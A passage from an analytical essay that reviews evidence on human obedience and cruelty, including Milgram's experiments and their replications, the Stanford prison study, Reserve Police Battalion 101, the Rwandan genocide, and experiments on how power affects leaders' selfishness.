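The overall 43.6% depends on which versions of the experiment Milgram ran, so it isn't an estimate of how many people would obey a cruel order. The 65% has a similar problem. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026), an article on how social psychologists came to take a dark view of human nature, cites historical work suggesting that Milgram adjusted his procedure until it produced high compliance. His result shows that most people will obey a cruel order in some situation, but not that they do so readily.

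The bottom row of the table is strong evidence that they don't. When participants could choose the shock level themselves, only one in 40 used the highest. In another version, all 20 participants stopped when the experimenter told them to, even though the learner wanted to carry on. With other factors held constant, the odds of reaching 450 volts were about 16 times lower when the experimenter didn't explicitly order stronger shocks.

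People were also much more reluctant to shock someone they knew. Only three of 20 obeyed fully, which is well below the rate for strangers, though the sample is too small to give a precise rate (the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 38%). In three versions, the learner mentioned at the start that he had heart trouble. This had no effect on obedience once Nick Haslam and colleagues accounted for the other differences between versions, a result that is harder to reconcile with concern for the learner.

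### Later attempts

Ethics committees no longer allow the full experiment, so Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, stopped at 150 volts, when the learner first asks to be released. In the version he copied, 79% of Milgram's participants who went past that point continued to the end. According to FORRT's *Obedience to Authority*, a guide to replications, 70% of Burger's participants were willing to go on, compared with 82.5% of Milgram's. If 79% of those willing to go on had also continued to the end, about 55% of Burger's participants would have reached 450 volts (0.70 × 0.79).

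One of Milgram's more hopeful findings, that people obey less after seeing others refuse, did not reappear in Burger's replication. Participants who watched another "teacher" refuse to continue obeyed as often as everyone else. But they saw only one person quietly stop at 90 volts, whereas Milgram's participants saw two people defy the experimenter, at 150 and 210 volts.

Doliński, Grzyb and colleagues (2017), in *Would You Deliver an Electric Shock in 2015?*, ran a ten-switch version of Milgram's obedience experiment in Poland. According to a summary by SPSP, a society of social psychologists, 90% of the 80 participants pressed the last switch. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, tested whether brief acquaintance with the learner makes a difference. Half of their 80 participants first spent about eight minutes teaching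 the learner his syllables. Of these, 77.5% pressed all ten switches, compared with 90% of those who only tested him. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.13), though the experimenter had to prompt the teaching group more often.

The Polish team left out the learner's final cry to be released, to make the session less upsetting. Milgram's participants were most likely to quit at that cry, so the 90% in the 2025 study probably overstates how many would have carried on after hearing it. The Polish participants had also heard at least three times that they could leave and keep their pay, which makes their obedience more surprising.

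### Did they believe it?

Gina Perry, a psychologist who has spent years in Milgram's archive, thinks many participants saw through the deception. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry, Brannigan and colleagues, 2020) uses an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata. In 18 of the 23 versions of the experiment, participants who fully believed they were causing pain stopped at lower shocks on average than those who had doubts. In an earlier study of 91 conversations recorded right after the sessions, most obedient participants defended themselves by saying the learner wasn't really being harmed, according to PsyPost (2019).

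Participants who had just gone to 450 volts had an obvious reason to say they doubted the shocks were real, and perhaps to believe it. The correlation between doubt and obedience could therefore arise because doubt made people more willing to obey or because obeying made them more likely to report doubt. The correlation is also too weak to explain away the main result. In Milgram's follow-up questionnaire, about 56% of participants said they had fully believed the shocks were painful, and another 24% had doubts but thought they probably were. If those figures applied to the version in which 62.5% obeyed, and all of the 44% who had any doubt went to the end, then another 18.5% of participants must have obeyed while fully believing the shocks were painful. That is a third of the believers (18.5 ÷ 56).

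Doris, Niemi and Machery (2024), in *True believers*, also reject the idea that participants generally doubted the shocks were real. They argue that such doubt can't easily explain how participants behaved in the original experiments and the many replications, or what they said afterward. In 1972, Charles Sheridan and Richard King removed this doubt by having students give real shocks to a puppy they could see and hear. Twenty of the 26 students went to the highest level. The result may not apply to human victims, and the students may have trusted that no university would let them injure the puppy. Caspar (2021), in *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, describes a safer way to test obedience using real shocks to people. Volunteers take turns as "agent" and "victim", and the agent receives orders to give the victim mildly painful shocks.

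Perry also complains that the experimenter departed from the script. The recordings show that he often went well beyond his four scripted phrases when people tried to stop. Some participants therefore faced more pressure than others, which makes the results less comparable across versions. It also means that some people recorded as obedient had refused several times and would have counted as disobedient in a stricter experiment.

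### Orders, causes and awkwardness

Milgram thought people under authority enter an "agentic state", in which they stop feeling responsible and see themselves as instruments of someone else's will. Alex Haslam and Stephen Reicher (2012) reject this in *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*. They argue that participants continued because they identified with the experimenter and thought they were serving science, which they call "engaged followership". One piece of evidence is that the fourth phrase, the only outright order, never worked, though it should have worked best if people were simply obedient.

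Grzyb and Dolinski reply that "you have no other choice" also contradicted the assurance at the start that participants could leave whenever they liked. They add that committed followers should not have needed so much prompting or suffered such acute stress, and cite a recent experiment in which people obeyed just as much when they thought the study was a commercial marketing test.

A March 2026 report by Petrova, *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram’s obedience experiments*, describes more evidence against the idea that participants obeyed out of a commitment to science. David Kaposi and David Sumeghy listened to 136 of Milgram's recordings and checked whether participants followed the five steps of the memory test, such as announcing the voltage and reading out the correct answer. None of the fully obedient participants followed every step throughout, and they broke the procedure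 in 48.4% of their shock sequences. Most often, they read the next question while the learner was still screaming, so he couldn't have heard it. Participants who eventually quit broke the procedure in 30.6% of the sequences they completed.

That comparison between obedient participants and those who quit is weaker evidence than it seems, because errors became more common as the protests grew louder, and those who quit left before the worst of it. Still, the recordings make it hard to believe that obedient participants cared mainly about producing good data on memory. Many sound as if they were trying to get through something horrible as fast as possible.

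Participants may also have been afraid of making a scene. Grzyb and Dolinski cite an analysis that sorted Milgram's versions by whether stopping required a direct confrontation with the experimenter. An average of 54.6% of participants went to the end when it did, compared with 11.3% when it didn't. Milgram wrote that participants dreaded seeming arrogant if they broke off to the experimenter's face.

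These explanations can all be partly true, and most of them involve wanting someone's approval. In terms of Byrnes's model, the participants' desire for the experimenter's approval competed with their sympathy for the learner. Brain scans by Caspar and colleagues (2020) suggest that orders may also weaken this sympathy. Regions associated with empathy responded less to a victim's pain when participants shocked the victim on orders than when they chose to.

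### Mock prisons

Philip Zimbardo's Stanford prison study of 1971 seemed to show that people would become cruel without orders if given the right role. Zimbardo paid 24 male students to act as guards or prisoners in a university basement, assigning the roles at random. Some guards humiliated the prisoners so badly that he stopped the two-week study after six days.

In *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019), Thibault Le Texier used the study's archive and interviews with participants to show that Zimbardo's team told the guards how to treat the prisoners, and took several of the harshest rules from an earlier mock prison that students had run in a dormitory. Some guards thought their job was to help produce results, and didn't realise that they were research subjects too. The sample may also have been unrepresentative. When Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland (2007) placed similar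 newspaper advertisements, people who answered one for a study of "prison life" were more aggressive and less empathetic than people who answered one that didn't mention prison.

In 2001, Reicher and Alex Haslam set up another mock prison with the BBC and did not tell the guards how to behave. The guards were uneasy about their power, and the prisoners overthrew them. According to Pacific Standard's *Rethinking the Classic 'Obedience' Studies*, participants "did not conform automatically to their assigned role", but a "draconian" hierarchy eventually emerged. The study involved only 15 men, filmed for television, so it is anecdotal evidence, as is the Stanford study. The Stanford study is best treated as showing what some young men will do when researchers encourage them, which makes it closer to Milgram's work than Zimbardo intended.

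### Harm without orders

Economists have found that people will commit a milder kind of cruelty without being asked. In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (2001), Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald let groups of four people win money by betting, and gave some of them an arbitrary advantage. Each player could then destroy the others' winnings by paying between 2% and 25% of the amount destroyed, and nearly two-thirds did so. They destroyed more of the richer players' money, and many seemed to care whether those players deserved their winnings, so some of the apparent spite may have been a crude sense of fairness.

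*The Pleasure of Being Nasty* (2009), by Klaus Abbink and Abdolkarim Sadrieh, describes an experiment in which two players could each destroy some of the other's earnings but gained nothing by doing so. In one version, some of the money might also be destroyed at random, so victims couldn't tell whether the other player was responsible. Players in that version chose to destroy money in almost 40% of decisions, far more often than when the victim would know.

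As in the dictator game, some players may have destroyed money because being given the option suggested that the experimenters wanted them to use it. But suggestion alone doesn't explain the effect of hiding the blame, because players could destroy money in both versions and mostly held back when the victim would know who had done it.

A few people seem to enjoy hurting others. For *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism* (2013), Erin Buckels, Daniel Jones and Delroy Paulhus offered 71 people a choice of unpleasant jobs: killing bugs in a modified coffee grinder, helping someone else kill them, cleaning toilets, or holding a hand in ice water. The bugs had names such as Muffin, and a hidden barrier kept them safe from the blades. About 27% chose to kill and another 27% chose to help. Those who chose killing scored highest on a questionnaire about enjoying cruelty, which suggests that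 some of them chose it partly because it appealed to them.

In a second experiment, participants could blast an innocent opponent with loud noise. People with several unpleasant traits, including psychopathy, did so when it was easy, but only those who scored high on sadism would do extra boring work for the chance. The sample was again small, and most people would consider killing a woodlouse much less serious than hurting a person. Still, a preference for causing pain is worse than a lack of concern, and a weak social reward wouldn't be enough to explain that preference.

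### The price of a stranger's pain

In *Harm to Others Outweighs Harm to Self in Moral Decision Making* (2014), Molly Crockett and colleagues tested whether people would readily accept money for a stranger's pain, as they should if most people were indifferent to strangers. They paired 160 people who never met, and one member of each pair, the decider, chose between options such as more money with more electric shocks and less money with fewer. The decider always got the money, but the shocks would go to the decider in some choices and to the stranger in others. The shocks were real and mildly painful, and the researchers carried out one of the choices at the end.

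To measure how much each decider disliked causing pain, they used a simple model of the value of the more painful option:

value = (1 − κ) × extra money − κ × extra shocks

κ (kappa) runs from 0, for someone who cares only about money, to 1, for someone who would refuse any sum. The decider is indifferent when each extra shock brings in κ ÷ (1 − κ) pounds. On average, people gave up about 20p per shock to spare themselves and about 40p to spare the stranger, which corresponds to a κ of about 0.17 for their own pain and 0.29 for the stranger's.

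So the typical decider treated a stranger's pain as worse than their own, although the stranger would never know who had decided. People behaved better than the dictator game would suggest, and the result resembles the wallet study, in which people disliked taking something more than they valued giving. They may have done this without caring more about the stranger than about themselves. Crockett and colleagues suggest that people are unsure how badly a shock will hurt someone else and don't want to be responsible for getting it wrong. Most would still shock a stranger for enough money. Someone who required 40p per shock would accept any offer above £8 to give a stranger 20 shocks.

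The deciders had nobody else to blame, whereas Milgram's experimenter told anyone who asked that he was responsible for whatever happened to the learner. In *Alive and well after all these years*, Burger (2011) reports that 66.7% of the participants who stopped early in his replication had said something suggesting they felt responsible for the learner, compared with 12.2% of those who continued. People who had decided to stop may have talked about responsibility to justify stopping, but together with Abbink and Sadrieh's findings on hidden destruction, this suggests that people harm others more easily when the blame can fall elsewhere.

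### Is kindness only local?

Shard theory offers a straightforward explanation of Milgram's results. Children receive thousands of rewards for obeying parents, teachers and doctors, whose instructions are usually sensible, so they learn to defer to people who seem to know what they are doing. They also learn not to hurt people. Both are shards, so their strength depends on the situation. In the laboratory, a calm scientist in charge strongly activates deference, while a man behind a wall only weakly activates concern about hurting him.

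The explanation fits much of the table. Obedience fell as the learner came closer, and almost vanished when there were no orders to follow. Besides the lack of clear responsibility, the explanation fits three other features that Burger thinks made the situation so hard to resist. The situation was unfamiliar, so participants looked to the expert for guidance. They had to work quickly, with no time to think. And the shocks rose in small steps, with the last switch, at 450 volts, only 3% stronger than the one before, so no single step looked much like the decision to hurt someone.

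However, if everyone had refused, a shard theorist could have explained that too, by saying that concern for others was stronger than deference. A fairer test is to make the situation more familiar and see whether people behave better. Two studies of nurses come close to this. In 1966, Charles Hofling and colleagues had an unknown "doctor" telephone nurses on duty and tell them to give a patient twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. Of 22 nurses, 21 were on their way to give it when an observer stopped them. In 1977, Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the test with an overdose of Valium, which nurses knew well, and let them talk to colleagues. Two of 18 were ready to give it.

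The colleagues may have contributed to the change as much as the familiar drug did, and nurses may have become more assertive in the intervening decade. But the change is what shard theory would predict, and it suggests that people can learn to resist authority in a particular kind of situation.

This explanation is consistent with the modest version of Pope and Turner's claim, that people care about each other at least some of the time. Milgram's participants were plainly distressed by what they were doing, which makes little sense if they felt nothing for the learner. But the explanation seriously weakens the claim that human value formation is reliable. Participants who obeyed a stranger in a lab coat despite their concern for the learner didn't meet the standard of decent conduct under orders. These are learning failures, because the participants had ordinary rewards and an ordinary upbringing.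 A shard theorist can fairly reply that most of life takes place in familiar situations, where good habits guide behavior. That is less reassuring if deference is one of those habits, or if the people giving the orders can choose the situation.

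## Atrocity and accepted cruelty in history

Milgram's participants only thought they were hurting someone, but on 13 July 1942 about 500 German policemen received orders to commit a massacre, and their commander allowed some of them to opt out. In *One Day in Jozefow*, the historian Christopher Browning (1991) reconstructed what happened from the judicial records of their unit, Reserve Police Battalion 101. Investigators had interrogated at least 210 of its former members.

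Most of the men were from Hamburg. They were dockers, lorry drivers, warehouse workers and salesmen. Their average age was 39, and the army thought them too old for the front. Nobody had chosen them for their cruelty or trained them for mass murder. They had grown up before the Nazis took power, in one of the least Nazified cities in Germany, and most belonged to a social class that had opposed the party. About a quarter were party members by 1942.

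### The offer at Józefów

At daybreak in the Polish village of Józefów, Major Wilhelm Trapp, close to tears, told the battalion that they had to send the young Jewish men to a labour camp and shoot everyone else, about 1,500 women, children and old people. He said that any of the older men in the battalion who didn't feel up to it could step out. One man did, and his captain began to berate him. Trapp told the captain to be quiet, and another ten or twelve men came forward.

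Two or three percent of the battalion stepped out, but more were reluctant. The men had only moments to decide, in front of all their comrades. During the day, some asked their sergeants for other work, some hid among the trucks, and some shot one or two people and couldn't go on. Browning later estimated that 10% to 20% of the reserve policemen refused or evaded the killing. Most men in the firing squads kept shooting at point-blank range until the end.

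The men who refused to shoot faced only minor consequences. A lieutenant who had objected the night before spent the day escorting the labourers. He went on avoiding such operations, and his superiors later sent him home and promoted him. Others who refused got extra guard duty and no promotion. The men who had shot all day found later killings much easier. The battalion eventually shot about 38,000 people, according to *Listening to the Perpetrators of Genocide* (Caspar, 2024).

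### Believers or conformists

Daniel Goldhagen, a political scientist, thinks such men had little reluctance to overcome. In *The "Willing Executioners"/"Ordinary Men" Debate* (Goldhagen, Browning and Wieseltier, 1996), he argues that most Germans already believed Jews were evil and dangerous and had to be eliminated, so the killers thought they were doing something necessary and just. Some members of Battalion 101 ordered photographs of the killings as souvenirs. One recalled that so many men volunteered for the firing squads that some had to stay behind.

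Browning replied that the killers were less uniform than this. A Jewish man who passed as a Pole and worked as an interpreter at a German police post in Mir, Belorussia, remembered that three of its 13 policemen never took part in operations against Jews, and that nobody seemed to mind. Battalion 101 included 14 young men from Luxembourg, who had not grown up with German antisemitism. A German witness remembered them being at every operation. Two of them later published accounts that listed their acts of resistance in detail but never mentioned Jews. Browning infers that the Luxembourgers killed like the others, which is plausible but relies heavily on the two men's silence about Jews.

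Goldhagen's best evidence comes from a death march in the last weeks of the war. One of Himmler's adjutants had ordered the guards to stop killing Jews, so obedience can't explain why they went on to kill 275 of the 580 Jewish women on the march and none of the roughly 600 other prisoners. Antisemitism clearly influenced whom people were willing to kill, but it alone doesn't explain why policemen at Józefów vomited, drank and refused to talk about the massacre afterwards.

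Both explanations describe failures of learning. If Goldhagen is right, the policemen had absorbed their culture's norms thoroughly but lacked concern for outsiders. If Browning is right, many of them also failed to act decently under orders, since they did something that repelled them when they could have opted out.

### One man in six

A single battalion carried out the killings at Józefów, whereas a large part of Rwanda's male population took part in the genocide of 1994. Hutu extremists and their followers killed at least 500,000 people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. Government officials have put the number of perpetrators as high as three million, which would be every Hutu adult in the country. Straus (2004), in *How many perpetrators were there in the Rwandan genocide*, worked out a better estimate by interviewing 210 convicted prisoners who had confessed.

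He asked them how many people had joined in their attack and from how wide an area. On average, 22 attackers came from each cellule, the smallest unit of local government, and he estimated that genocide had occurred in 5,852 cellules. Multiplying the two gives 128,744 people. He then added soldiers, militiamen and people who joined on other days, partly by informed guesswork, and estimated a total of 175,000 to 210,000, or 14% to 17% of Hutu men aged 18 to 54.

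Later research suggests slightly higher figures. *Why Some Killed and Others Did Not* estimates that one in five Hutu men committed violence, and found few significant differences between those who did and those who didn't. *Analyzing Participation in the 1994 Genocide in Rwanda* estimates that courts found about 230,000 people guilty of violent offences. The total rises to between 847,000 and 888,000 with those guilty only of property crimes, such as looting.

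Psychopathy can't explain participation on this scale. If 1.2% of Rwanda's 1.26 million adult Hutu men were psychopaths, there were about 15,000 of them. Even if all of them took part, they made up less than a tenth of the perpetrators. In Battalion 101, the same rate would give about six psychopaths.

Psychopaths could still have done a larger share of the killing. Straus counts anyone who joined a group that killed or seriously injured civilians, and the prisoners he interviewed admitted to an average of 0.7 killings each. He shows that if 180,000 ordinary participants killed at that rate, the other 20,000 perpetrators would have been responsible for about 75% of the deaths. That group would not be much larger than the estimated number of psychopaths, but it would consist largely of soldiers and militiamen, whose guns and grenades could explain most of the difference in killings per person.

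### What the killers said

In his later book, Straus concludes that the main motives were intimidation by other Hutus and fear during a civil war and after the president's assassination. He treats ethnicity more as a background condition. Shaw (2007), in *Review of Straus, The Order of Genocide*, thinks this supports Browning's emphasis on group pressure over Goldhagen's emphasis on ideology.

Caspar's interviews support the same conclusion. Of 49 perpetrators, 33 blamed orders from the "bad government", ten said someone had forced them, nine cited the group and only two said they had killed Tutsis because of their race. One man said that killers had found a person hiding in his home and murdered his father for it.

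People convicted of genocide have good reason to blame the government and play down their hatred, and Straus warns that motives are among the things prisoners are most likely to distort. But the threats against Hutus were often real, since the killers also murdered those who refused to take part. A Rwandan farmer who joined an attack to protect his children is therefore weaker evidence of bad values than a policeman who took part in the killing at Józefów when he could have refused.

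Neither case shows what share of people in general would join a massacre. Historians study these events because they were terrible, and Battalion 101 is famous partly because so many of its members gave testimony. Browning knew of no other commander who had so openly invited his men not to take part, although Goldhagen says men in at least nine police battalions knew they didn't have to kill. Straus identified one commune under government control, Giti, where no genocide took place. Places like Giti get far less attention, and the many villages where nobody tried to organise a massacre get none.

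### Slavery and torture

Selection is less of a problem with cruelty that whole societies accepted for centuries. Slavery existed in ancient Greece and Rome, in China, across the Islamic world, and in many African and American societies before Europeans arrived. In the American slave states in 1860, about a quarter of free families owned at least one person. Owners could legally whip the people they held and sell children away from their parents.

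Many slaveholders had learned from their parents, churches and courts that slavery was right, but others knew it was wrong. Thomas Jefferson called slavery a "hideous blot", yet he owned more than 600 people over his lifetime and freed fewer than ten of them. Both kinds of slaveholder wronged the people they enslaved, but Jefferson also failed the standard of decent conduct under temptation, because he kept profiting from something he thought was wrong.

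From the thirteenth to the eighteenth century, courts in much of continental Europe could convict someone of a capital crime only with a confession or the testimony of two eyewitnesses. If there was only one witness, or strong circumstantial evidence, the judge could order torture to get a confession. The suspect then had to repeat it away from the torture chamber, and anyone who took it back could be tortured again. The two-witness rule was meant to protect innocent people from conviction on thin evidence, so a judge could order torture because he took his duties seriously.

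The Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria argued in 1764 that torture acquits strong criminals and condemns weak innocents, and most European states abolished it within a few decades. But the legal historian John Langbein has argued that the decline began earlier, when courts came to need fewer confessions because they were willing to convict on less evidence and impose lighter sentences than death. If he is right, much of the improvement came from changes in the rules of evidence and did not require judges to become more compassionate.

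### Violence at home

Violence against women is still common, and it often comes from people who should care about the victim most. According to the World Health Organization's fact sheet *Violence against women* (2026), 840 million women, nearly one in three, have experienced violence from a partner or sexual violence from someone else. Among women aged 15 and over who have had a partner, 24.7% have experienced physical or sexual violence from one.

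These figures count victims, and the share of men who are violent depends on how many partners people have. If everyone had one partner, about 25% of men would have to be violent to produce these figures. If everyone had two, and violent men attacked both of theirs, about 13% would be enough (1 − √0.753 ≈ 0.13). Both percentages are many times the prevalence of psychopathy.

The figures count a man who hit his wife once, thirty years ago, the same as one who beats her every week, so they don't show that so many men lack concern for their partners. But WHO thinks the true prevalence is probably much higher, because many women don't report the violence. Partner violence complicates the claim that nearly everyone meets the least demanding standard, concern for people close by. A man may grieve when his wife is ill and still hit her when she defies him.

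The WHO lists attitudes that justify violence as normal among the risk factors for it. Rates of partner violence vary widely between regions and are highest in Oceania, at 37%. Some violent husbands may be following local norms while failing their wives.

### Conscience switched off, or on

The psychologist Albert Bandura uses the term moral disengagement to explain how people with ordinary consciences can be cruel. In *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (1999), he argues that people usually avoid cruelty because they would condemn themselves for it, but that this self-condemnation has to be activated. They can prevent it by redescribing the act as worthy, shifting or spreading responsibility, ignoring the consequences, or blaming or dehumanising the victim.

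In Battalion 101, Trapp reminded his men that bombs were falling on women and children in Germany, which made the massacre sound like part of a fair fight. Men who had guarded ghettos while others drove the Jews onto trains said later that they had only been "in the police cordon". It is hard to tell whether such thoughts made the killing possible or only made it easier to live with, because most of the testimony dates from two decades later.

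The anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai think that conscience often drives violence. In their theory of virtuous violence, most people who hurt others feel at the time that they are doing what a relationship requires, such as avenging a brother or disciplining a child. *Can Violence Be Virtuous* (2015), a Marshall Project interview about their book, cites their finding that more than half of urban homicides arise from vendettas between individuals or groups. Fiske and Rai don't claim that morality is the only motive, and in *The prevailing wisdom* (2014) they add that people usually have several conflicting motives.

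The theory explains feuds and Goldhagen's believers well, but it fits Józefów less well, because most of the men there were bitter about what they had done. It also defines morality very broadly, as making relationships match the ideals of one's culture. By that definition, a man who beats his wife for disobeying him is acting morally if his culture expects wives to obey. The definition may describe how he feels, but it also makes it easy to find moral motives for almost any violence.

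False beliefs are a more charitable explanation, but they do not account for all of the killing. One German policeman said he had believed the propaganda that all Jews were criminals who had caused Germany's decline after the First World War. If people kill only because they wrongly think they are in danger, their values may be sound and correcting the facts should stop them. But the victims included babies, and beliefs about partisans or bombing raids gave no reason to think a baby was dangerous. People are also quick to believe what excuses them, and slaveholders had a financial interest in thinking that slaves were better off in slavery.

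Peer pressure can lead people to kill even without such beliefs. One policeman at Józefów said he hadn't wanted his comrades to think him a coward. Another thought the Jews would die whether or not he took part. Goldhagen objects that peer pressure could push men towards killing only if the group already approved of it. That doesn't follow, because each man may privately hate the task while assuming the others expect him to do it. When one man stepped forward to be excused and Trapp protected him, ten or twelve others quickly followed. As in Milgram's experiments, the wish for approval can override sympathy.

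### Refusers, rescuers and abolitionists

Other people resisted the same pressures. Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, has recognised more than 28,000 non-Jews who risked their lives to save Jews. They were a tiny fraction of the population of occupied Europe, but the count leaves out undocumented rescuers. In Poland, the penalty for hiding a Jew was death. Few people would take such a risk, so the low number of rescuers is a poor measure of how many people cared. In Rwanda, about four in five Hutu men committed no violence, though some of them may never have been pressured to.

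Concern often depended on knowing the victim. The lieutenant who refused at Józefów explained that he had known many Jews through his business. A survivor wrote to Browning after reading his book. At 15, the survivor had polished the boots of German policemen in the town of Auschwitz, and two of them had offered him false papers so he could escape to Germany as a Pole. Browning didn't know what became of their company, but guessed that most of its men would have killed Jews if ordered to.

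The British campaign against slavery is better evidence of concern for outsiders. In the early 1790s, hundreds of thousands of people signed petitions against the slave trade or gave up sugar grown by slaves, most of whom they would never meet. Britain banned the trade in 1807 and then spent decades suppressing other countries' slave ships. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimate that about 5,000 British people died in this effort and that it cost nearly 2% of national income a year for sixty years. But when Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, it paid £20 million in compensation to the owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved.

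### Has violence declined?

The criminologist Manuel Eisner estimates that western Europe's annual homicide rate was roughly 20 to 40 per 100,000 people in the late Middle Ages and about one per 100,000 in the late twentieth century. The old records are patchy, and modern surgeons save people who would once have died of their wounds, but much of the decline came before modern medicine.

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that nearly every kind of violence has declined, including war, torture and cruelty to children. Critics mostly accept the fall in homicide in Europe and dispute the rest. They question his figures for prehistoric societies. They also question whether deaths as a share of world population are the right measure, since violence killed more people in the twentieth century than in any earlier one.

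A decline in war is especially hard to establish because a few enormous wars account for most of the deaths. If a war as deadly as the Second World War broke out at random once a century on average, the chance of going 80 years without one would be about 45% (e^−0.8). Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist, calculated in 2018 that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last at least another century to count as a statistically significant trend.

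Human genes can't have changed much in the 600 years over which homicide fell, so similar reward circuitry must have produced both the medieval murder rate and the modern one. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to make people less violent, but it means inborn rewards don't guarantee the lower rate.

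## How people behave when they hold power over others

Someone who robs a neighbour in a modern European city risks arrest, and someone who is merely rude risks losing friends. Such risks explain much of the good conduct that researchers observe, because most people deal mainly with others who are about as strong as they are and can hit back, complain or leave. A prison governor or an absolute monarch deals mainly with people who can do none of these things.

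The records of real leaders don't show whether power makes people worse, because a corrupt minister may have changed in office or may have sought office for the bribes. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning power at random.

### Leaders chosen by lot

For *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues recruited 478 business students at a Swiss university and made 162 of them leaders. Each leader set the pay of one or three anonymous followers in the same room. By default, a leader with one follower got 220 points and the follower got 190. The leader could give up 10 points to raise the follower's pay by 20, or take an extra 50 by cutting the follower's pay by 60. Some leaders had a fourth option, to take an extra 150 by cutting their followers' pay by 180. The table shows the estimated share of leaders who chose a selfish option.

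| | One follower | Three followers |
|---|---|---|
| Three options | 39% | 61% |
| Four options | 59% | 78% |

Bendahan and colleagues suppose that breaking a norm feels bad and that power dulls the feeling. But the leaders' feelings may not have changed. A leader who feels guilty enough to require 100 extra points before breaking the norm will turn down 50 and accept 150. Having three followers also made the harm less noticeable, because the 60-point loss was split among them and each lost only 20. Real power often works this way too, since a minister can steal more than a clerk can while taking only a little from each victim.

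In a second experiment, the students first said what a responsible leader would do, and 97% chose the default or the generous option. The experimenters announced this result, then had 168 leaders make 15 decisions in three stages. All the leaders began with one follower and three options, but 72 of them got two more followers in the second stage and the 150-point option in the third. Among those 72, the estimated share who were selfish in every round of a stage rose from 20% to 25% and then to 39%. Among the other leaders, it stayed between 13% and 15%. Most of the rise came when the 72 leaders got the 150-point option, which fits the idea that power gave them more opportunity to be selfish without changing their values.

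Only 19% of the leaders who gained power kept throughout the last two stages to the standard they had endorsed, compared with 47% of the leaders who didn't gain power. Leaders who scored high on an honesty questionnaire behaved better at the start, but power affected them as much as anyone else. It affected leaders with high testosterone more. Mead (2018) suggests that power may make such people feel entitled. However, a sample of 168 is small for a result that depends on both power and hormones.

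### Feeling powerful

Most psychologists have studied power with simpler methods, often by asking people to write about a time when they had it, and this work has replicated poorly. In *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006), Adam Galinsky and colleagues reported that people who had been thinking about having power were more likely to draw an E on their foreheads so that it read correctly to themselves but backwards to anyone facing them. This seemed to show that power makes people less inclined to take others' viewpoints. Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016) repeated the test with about 3,400 participants in *Many Labs 3*, and FORRT records this as a failed replication. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017) tried again in person and online, and found an overall odds ratio of 0.85 (0.55 to 1.33), where 1 means no effect.

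Other methods have similar problems. Ranehill (2015) confirmed that people who adopt an expansive "power pose" say they feel more powerful, but FORRT's *Power Posing* lists three replications of the original study, and two failed while one had mixed results. In *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?*, Imada, Hopthrow and Zibell report that an exercise meant to make people feel powerful didn't do so in two of three studies. In the third it did, but participants cared no less about their reputations. Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues add in *Low power individuals in social power research* that many experiments compare powerful people with powerless ones and have no neutral group, so an effect credited to power may come from powerlessness.

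Pooled studies also give mixed results. Zhang and Wei (2023) combined 132 samples and found that people with more power behave less ethically, while people with more status, meaning the respect of others, behave better. But *Elevated power promotes prosocial behavior more than elevated status* (2025) found in experiments that people in powerful roles were more willing than people in high-status roles to help someone when doing so would hurt their own reputation. Both results make sense if power frees people from worrying about what others think, since that worry can prevent good deeds as well as bad ones. Wealth also makes people less dependent on others, and according to a meta-analysis reported by Kara-Yakoubian (2025), people of higher social class are slightly more prosocial.

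How people use power may depend largely on what they were like before they had it. Lamprinakos and colleagues (2024) found that power can increase or reduce cheating, depending on what a person already thinks about cheating. *Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026) summarises a review of more than 400 studies, which concluded that power amplifies leaders' existing traits.

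The effect of power on prosocial behaviour may also depend on whether other people are watching. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) pooled 106 results from 14,871 people and found no significant effect overall. Power increased prosocial behaviour by 0.75 standard deviations when others could see what participants did and reduced it by 0.37 when they couldn't, though the interval for the reduction (−0.76 to 0.02) just includes zero.

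Those estimates rest on only 10 visible and 13 private results, and some of the data look doubtful. Four of the visible results seem to be two experiments each counted twice, in unpublished and published form, because their sample sizes and shares of women match exactly. The other six are all positive, between 0.45 and 1.04, so the finding probably still holds in a weaker form. The private results are less secure, because five of the 13 are negative estimates whose printed intervals lie mostly or entirely above zero.

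### Do callous people rise?

Experiments that choose leaders at random don't account for who wants to lead. Outside the laboratory, people compete for power, and those who care little about others may want it more or try harder to get it.

Suppose 1.2% of adults are psychopaths, the estimate from Hare's checklists, and each is three times as likely as anyone else to reach a senior post. Their share of those posts is then:

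(3 × 0.012) ÷ (3 × 0.012 + 0.988) ≈ 3.5%

The threefold advantage is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on how often it applies. If psychopaths had the same advantage at each promotion, they would hold about 10% of the posts after two promotions and about half after four. The highest rate in the published surveys is only 21%, so any advantage must be smaller or wear off as colleagues find out what someone is like.

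In a 2010 study, Paul Babiak, Craig Neumann and Robert Hare assessed 203 American managers with Hare's psychopathy checklist, and about 4% reached the usual cut-off. That is close to the 3.5% in the example, but it is only about eight people, and companies had picked all 203 managers for management training.

*Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* describes an online survey of 5,400 people by the psychologist Kevin Dutton. Chief executives, lawyers, priests and chefs were among the ten British professions with the most psychopathic traits, and nurses and care workers were among those with the fewest. In another survey, of 3,388 people, Scott Lilienfeld and colleagues found that managers scored higher than other workers, but so did firefighters and miners, whose jobs require the fearlessness that the questionnaire counts as psychopathic. Participants in both surveys described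 themselves, and people might give bolder answers after a few years in charge.

If roughly 3.5% of people in senior posts are psychopaths, most misconduct by leaders probably comes from fairly ordinary people. The students whom Bendahan and colleagues made leaders hadn't competed for power, yet most of those given the most power took extra money. Which people gain power matters more for the worst abuses.

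### Malevolent rulers

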